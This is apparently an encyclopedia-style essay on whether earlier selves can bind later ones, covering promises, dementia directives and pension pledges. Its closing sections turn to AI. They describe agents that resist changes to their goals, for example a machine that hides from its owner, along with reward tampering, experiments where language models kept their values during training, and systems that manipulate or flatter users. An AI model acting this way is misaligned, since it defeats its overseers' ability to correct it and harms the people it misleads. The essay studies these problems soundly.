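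### Promises to other people

In Parfit's story, the wife makes a promise to her husband. If he had also promised the land to the peasants, and they had turned down work elsewhere because of it, his later change of heart would matter much less. Only the peasants could release him from that promise.

Schelling explains that the law draws a similar line, enforcing promises to other people, who need to rely on them, but not vows that people make to themselves. A guest at a weight-loss camp can't legally authorise the staff to keep him there once he asks to leave. But someone who wants discipline can bind himself by joining the army, because the army has its own interest in holding him to the contract. Schelling says that hardly anyone has considered how the law might enforce private vows, though he doesn't claim that it should.

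A promise to the peasants would give the heir a reason to hand over the land, but it wouldn't show that his old values had authority over his new ones. He would have the same kind of reason to keep a promise to sell the land to a railway company, even if he now thought the price too low. If connectedness mattered as much to promises as Parfit suggests, the heir might escape even this obligation by changing enough. Beck thinks nobody could then sincerely make a long-term promise. That seems a good reason to hold whole persons to their promises, however much they change.

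The wife's position is harder. If the young man could have made the document irrevocable but didn't because he trusted her, she has some reason to hesitate before letting him down. But if the man who trusted her is also the man now asking, he can excuse her.

### Dementia and the earlier self's instructions

In an advance directive, a person gives instructions about their care for a time when they can no longer decide. If the person develops dementia, these instructions may conflict with what they later seem to want. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. Suppose that when she was well, she signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

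Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, had already pointed out that we can consider such a person as she is now or in the light of her whole life, with dementia as only its last stage. He favoured the whole-life view for two reasons, the first of which concerns autonomy. As *Precedent Autonomy* (1999) reports, Dworkin thought that respecting the autonomy a person had when competent means following the decisions they made then about treatment in dementia, even when they now want something else. He called this precedent autonomy. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets people live by their own convictions, which Margo can no longer do.

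Dworkin's other reason concerns Margo's interests. Franklin-Hall (2024) explains in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that Dworkin distinguished experiential interests (having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones) from critical interests (things that make a life genuinely better, such as achievements and close relationships). A person's critical interests depend partly on their own view of what makes their life good. Dworkin thought that someone who has lost any sense of their life as a whole can't form such a view, so the last one they held still applies. Margo's enjoyment therefore doesn't show that treatment is good for her overall.

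The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that a patient's interests depend on what she is capable of now. Dignity and privacy matter to most competent people, but Dresser thought it made no sense to say they affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients. If Dresser is right, a directive that Margo can't understand or care about doesn't protect any interest she still has. Dresser also observed that people may be wrong about what dementia will be like. For example, Margo might have refused treatment because she wrongly expected to be miserable.

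In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska accepts that critical interests matter but denies that people with dementia have lost the ability to form them. She thinks someone can value a thing without having a view of their whole life, as long as they consider it good and can give some reason why. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can do this. In later work she required only that a person care about something in a sustained way. So if Margo still values or cares about things, her present outlook should guide her treatment. Following that outlook doesn't always favour prolonging life. Jaworska describes Mr O'Connor, whose religion once made him refuse to consider withholding life-saving treatment. He has lost most of his beliefs through his illness, and in his grief for his wife he says he is ready to die.

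Franklin-Hall thinks it is a mistake to give all the authority to one outlook. He imagines Ms Bell, who always wanted to keep certain heirlooms in the family and now, with advanced dementia, happily gives them to her neighbours. Suppose that at eighty-five she still cares about pleasing people, but by eighty-eight she no longer cares about anything in Jaworska's sense. On Jaworska's view, her old wish would not count at eighty-five but would count again at eighty-eight. This seems arbitrary, because whether that wish still matters shouldn't depend on whether she cares about something else.

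He suggests asking whether the person has revised the value in question. People who change their minds in the ordinary way can still understand what they used to value, so it makes sense to ask them why they changed. His example is Don, who meant to stay a bachelor but ended up with a wife and child and is delighted. Don can still see the appeal of having no family responsibilities, so his new values replace his old ones. If Ms Bell can no longer grasp why the heirlooms mattered, the disease has changed her outlook without her revising it. Her old value then gives her what Franklin-Hall calls an *enduring interest*, which counts alongside the pleasure she now takes in giving things away.

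When the two conflict, he asks us to imagine Ms Bell as she was just before her illness, but able to see and sympathise with her present life and about to take her later self's place. She might let the neighbours have the china as long as her daughter got the ring. This is an appealing way to reach a compromise, though it lets the unimpaired self make the final judgement. Franklin-Hall replies that only that self can consider both points of view. But like Anne's idealised adviser, the earlier Ms Bell may find it hard to appreciate a life she has never lived.

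On this account, Dworkin seems to overstate the case for following Margo's directive. Her earlier wish still counts if she can no longer understand it and it wasn't based on a false expectation that she would be miserable. But it would have to be weighed against the life she now enjoys. Franklin-Hall doesn't claim to settle such cases. His theory is about what is good for people with dementia, and he deliberately leaves out life-and-death decisions because they raise further moral questions.

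### Should anyone hold Fernando to his agreement?

Most people who change their values can still understand their old ones, and Fernando probably will too. Suppose he signs the irrevocable agreement to give part of his pension to charity, then asks for the money back after he retires. Whether anyone should refuse him depends on why he is asking.

Fernando might be asking because he has just had a frightening bill, and he might be glad of the donation again within a month. If so, refusing him would protect his stable outlook from a passing state, which is the reason for binding that the arguments support best. In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) considers "Ulysses contracts", in which someone asks another person to enforce their present wishes and ignore their later objections. He thinks people have the authority to make such a contract only if their earlier wishes better express the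 values they still hold later. Fernando meets this condition if he still cares about the charity and has merely panicked.

It may be hard to tell whether he has panicked or really changed. A waiting period would help, because a panic will usually pass in that time. Schelling notes that the law often uses compulsory delays to guard against impulsive decisions. A delay also restricts the later self much less than an irrevocable agreement does.

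Alternatively, the charity might have hired a nurse because it was counting on Fernando's money. He then has a commitment to honour, even if he will never care about the charity again. How much he owes depends on how far the charity has relied on him, and the charity could release him from the commitment.

But suppose he hasn't panicked and nobody has relied on the agreement. He has thought about it for years, he remembers why the charity mattered to him, and he now cares more about helping his children. The arguments give little support for holding him to the agreement for his younger self's sake when his new outlook is settled. The present-preference view may explain why it was rational for the younger man to sign, but it doesn't explain why anyone else should enforce his wishes now. Pettigrew's weighted average gives the younger self some say but no veto. By Franklin-Hall's test, Fernando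 has revised his values, as the middle-aged Russian probably has. Someone could still refuse to return the money because sick people need it more than his children do, but that reason doesn't depend on his younger self's authority.

Gandhi's friend can keep the pills locked up for a similar reason. He is protecting the people Gandhi might kill, and he would be just as right to do so if Gandhi had always wanted to kill them.

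## Artificial agents that can change their goals

A computer program that can rewrite its own code could change its goal directly, whereas Gandhi needs pills to change his values. An artificial agent's goal is the function it uses to rank outcomes. The agent wants something only in the sense that it picks whatever scores highest on that function.

According to the best-known argument about artificial agents that can change their goals, most would keep the goals they have. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless the designers deliberately counteract it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, reasons that an agent will probably do more for its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason now to prevent the goal from changing. This applies only to final goals. An agent will often revise the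 goals it uses as means when it learns something new.

Suppose a machine wants to plant as many trees as possible and expects to plant 100 a year for ten years. Its owner is considering changing its goal to building benches, after which it would plant only 5 trees a year, for shade. Judged by its present goal, keeping that goal scores 1,000 and changing it scores 50. The changed machine might build thousands of benches and rate the result highly, but benches don't count in this calculation. If the machine could avoid the change by hiding for a year, it would still plant 900 trees, so by its present goal it should hide. It should accept any loss of fewer than 950 trees to keep its goal.

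Like Gandhi, the machine resists a change to its goal because of what the change would lead to. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping a goal may matter even more than survival. If ten copies of a program all have the goal of planting trees, losing one would reduce the planting by at most a tenth, while changing the goal of all ten would prevent nearly all of it.

### Three ways to judge a change

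Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In one version of their model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will use at the next step. Each step gets a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

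Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and wants to win. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it wins 60% of its games now and would win 5% if it no longer cared about winning. The table shows how three kinds of agent would score the change if it took effect before the first game.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Keeping its goal | Changing its goal |
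|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present utility function | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The utility function it will have then | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. This is the highest score possible at any step, and the new function is far easier to satisfy than one that rewards winning at chess. The result resembles Zinke's machine for satisfying preferences. Everitt and colleagues worry that the agent might then care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, though they add that it might equally not mind being switched off.

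The ignorant agent is indifferent between the options because it assumes it will keep playing as well as before, so it might make the change by accident or damage its own circuits. Only the realistic agent predicts that its later self would stop trying to win, and it counts this as a loss.

The proof for the realistic agent starts by supposing that it is about to adopt a new way of acting that would do worse, by its original utility function, after some possible observation. Keeping its original way of acting would do at least as well after every observation and better after that one. Every observation has some chance of occurring in the model, so keeping the original way has a higher expected utility, and an agent that chooses optimally will keep it. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

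*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by Bill Hibbard, had already shown that an agent won't alter its utility function if it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and show that even an agent that breaks ties at random makes only changes that are harmless as judged by its original goal.

They concede that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, since they measure performance by the original utility function. So the theorem can't show that Anne should go by her present values. It assumes that rule and shows how an agent built to follow it would behave. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will play chess honestly. If the agent's goal is to receive the signal for a win, it might keep that goal and tamper with the program that sends the signal.

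### When a goal is worth changing

The proof also needs strong assumptions. The agent must know exactly what each modification would do. Its utilities can't depend on its modifications, so it can't care what sort of agent it is. Its observations can't depend on its modifications either, so nobody else can respond to what it wants.

Bostrom lists cases in which these assumptions fail. One involves self-effacing goals, like those in Macintosh's examples. A nursery that can read the tree-planting machine's code, for instance, might supply seedlings on credit only to machines that value paying their debts. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a harsher bargain, in which criminal systems add terms for obeying the law to their utility functions to avoid being locked up. If the machine would plant no trees during ten years' confinement, but could still plant 80 a year after being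 made to hate stealing seedlings, its present goal favours the bargain by 800 trees to none.

Other people may also simply prefer the agent to have a different goal, and it may have reason to please them. Or the agent might want to be motivated by compassion, much as Giang wants to value frivolity. Bostrom's remaining exception is that storing a goal uses resources. Suppose part of the machine's goal concerns planting on volcanic islands. Keeping that part in memory slows the machine, so it plants 2 fewer trees. The part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever mattering, and would then be worth 1,000 trees. Its expected benefit is 1 tree, less than the 2 lost by keeping it, so the machine should delete it.

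Bostrom adds that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift. Someone who decides to have a child, for example, might already want to become a person who cares about someone else for that person's own sake, or might want to be a parent, a role that brings this change with it. If Anne has no such desire, she is in the same position as the tree-planting machine.

### Goals picked at random

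Bostrom expects agents with a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations, to preserve those goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all the desires she could have. We have no reason to expect her to like any one outcome more than another, and we can't infer how much she likes one outcome from how much she likes others.

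Cases where Sia should change her goal are easy to invent. Suppose there are two buttons, and she wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing that makes her want the left one again. She could keep her original goal by always pressing the right button, but then she would never press the left one. If she presses whichever button she wants at the time, she presses the left one five times out of ten.

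Gallow still finds a tendency towards keeping desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will certainly lead her to choose *a*. She may also care whether her desires change, so she has three possible outcomes: keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, or changing them and getting *a*. She should change only if she likes the third best. If her ratings of the three come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that she should keep her desires is two in three. With ten prizes, it would be ten in eleven.

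This result comes from the choice of prizes that Sia keeps open and doesn't require any special loyalty to her desires. Gallow expects the same to hold in many other decisions, but he can't say how common they are. He also warns against treating "more likely than not" in one simple choice as a forecast of what a real system will do. Designers don't pick goals at random, and he allows that training a system for a task may make it more likely to want to do it. He finds no similar tendency for Sia to protect her own life or gather resources, so he thinks the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that superintelligent machines will probably cause a catastrophe.

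### Accepting correction

Goal preservation is desirable if the designers have chosen the right goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the goal is wrong, a realistic agent will resist the designers' attempts to correct it. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts such correction.

One proposal is to compensate the agent for a change of goal. The tree-planting machine expects to lose 950 trees if its owner changes its goal, so the designers could add 950 to its score when that happens. It would then have no reason to hide. But it would also have no reason to keep the owner's controls working, and if repairing them meant planting even one tree fewer, it would score higher by letting them break. The designers could instead make it value being correctable for its own sake, which would use Bostrom's exception for agents that care about their own goals. It would have to value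 this at more than 950 trees, and at more still if a later correction would mean losing more trees.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies another approach, in which the machine has a fixed goal of doing what its owner wants but is uncertain what that is. Suppose it assigns an 80% chance that the owner would value planting a new wood at 10 and a 20% chance that the owner would value it at −20. Planting regardless has an expected value of (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −20) = 4. If the owner knows which it is and can stop the machine, leaving the decision to the owner has an expected value of (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8. The machine therefore serves its goal better if the owner can stop it.

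This machine would learn a fact from being stopped, as Anne learned from the lottery result which ticket to want, and its final goal would stay the same. But a machine that was certain the owner wanted the wood would gain nothing by leaving the off switch alone. How designers build in the learning also matters. Everitt and colleagues note that if each lesson *replaced* the agent's utility function, a realistic agent would try to turn itself into one that couldn't learn.

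These arguments concern idealised agents, and today's language models may not have such well-defined goals. In some experiments, however, language models have acted to keep their existing values during further training.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and hopes they will endorse on reflection. Anthropic acknowledges that training on the document shapes this endorsement, so it doesn't treat the endorsement as strong evidence that the values are right. We needed the same caution with Anne, who might approve of brainwashing after undergoing it. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or retrain it, and doesn't want this to depend on Claude accepting Anthropic's reasons. That seems sensible, because a mistaken value might lead a model to reject those reasons.

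### When the system changes its user

An agent whose goal is to give people what they want can also succeed by changing what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order some. If its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, its best plan may be to soothe her worries about her health until she is happy eating badly.

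The standard model of such a system has a single reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can then change the reward function as well as the world.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, and the first showing would turn him into a believer. He now rates each showing at −100, but as a believer he would rate each at 100. Doing nothing scores 0 by either set of preferences. If the system shows him the material three times, the total is −300 by his original preferences and 300 by his later ones. Scoring each showing by the preferences he has at the time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises this total will convert him.

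Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring what a system does. Several resemble answers we have considered for Anne.

| Rule | Preferences that do the scoring | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the user has at each moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Final | Those the user ends up with | Ignores everything the user objected to earlier |
| Initial | Those the user starts with | Can trap users in old preferences or make them miserable |
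| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on that course, and may still allow bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | Those of each moment, but the system mustn't alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Designers have to decide which set is correct |
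| Unambiguous benefit | Every set the user could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The initial rule resembles the present-preference view, but it can still give a system reason to influence people. Under it, if Bob already believes the theories when the system starts, the system should win him back if he ever has doubts. The rule can also favour changing someone, as in a case adapted from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. If the assistant follows his initial preferences, it should push him into poetry and keep him there.

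Planning fewer steps ahead doesn't reliably help. The benefit of converting Bob starts only at the third step, so a system that planned one step ahead would leave him alone. But the same system would show people clickbait, which pleases them now and makes them distrust its later recommendations. A system that planned further ahead would take that distrust into account.

The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, it picks one that can't be improved by the standard of some of those preferences without becoming worse by the standard of others. This would protect Bob, because the conversion is worse than doing nothing by his original preferences. But, like the rule that both selves must endorse a change, it would also have ruled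 out the reluctant father's change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either risk harmful influence or are too cautious to be much use.

They also observe that the same numbers can apply to influence that seems good. If the conspiracy theories are replaced with concerts that Daniel dislikes at first, converting him may look like a favour. The two cases differ in how the change happens. Their model leaves this out because the preferences in it can't directly rank one way of being changed above another. In the model, Bob can dislike the videos but can't object to manipulation itself. Adding such objections might separate some good influence from bad, though designers would still have to decide whose objections count.

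In these deliberately simple examples, the system knows every preference a person might acquire and how to produce it. The authors reply that ignorance would only add to a problem that remains even with full knowledge. Their comparison with doing nothing may be harder to defend, because it is difficult to say what someone's preferences would have been without a recommender system they have used every day for ten years.

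In 2024, Carroll and colleagues connected the real-time rule with recommender systems that learn from clicks, and the final rule with the common practice of training language models on people's ratings of finished answers. They suggested that the latter could encourage flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main signal keeping flattery in check. Those ratings recorded whether people liked an answer when they read it. Learning whether the flattery had also changed what they valued would have required following the same people over time, as Bardi and colleagues did with police recruits and migrants.
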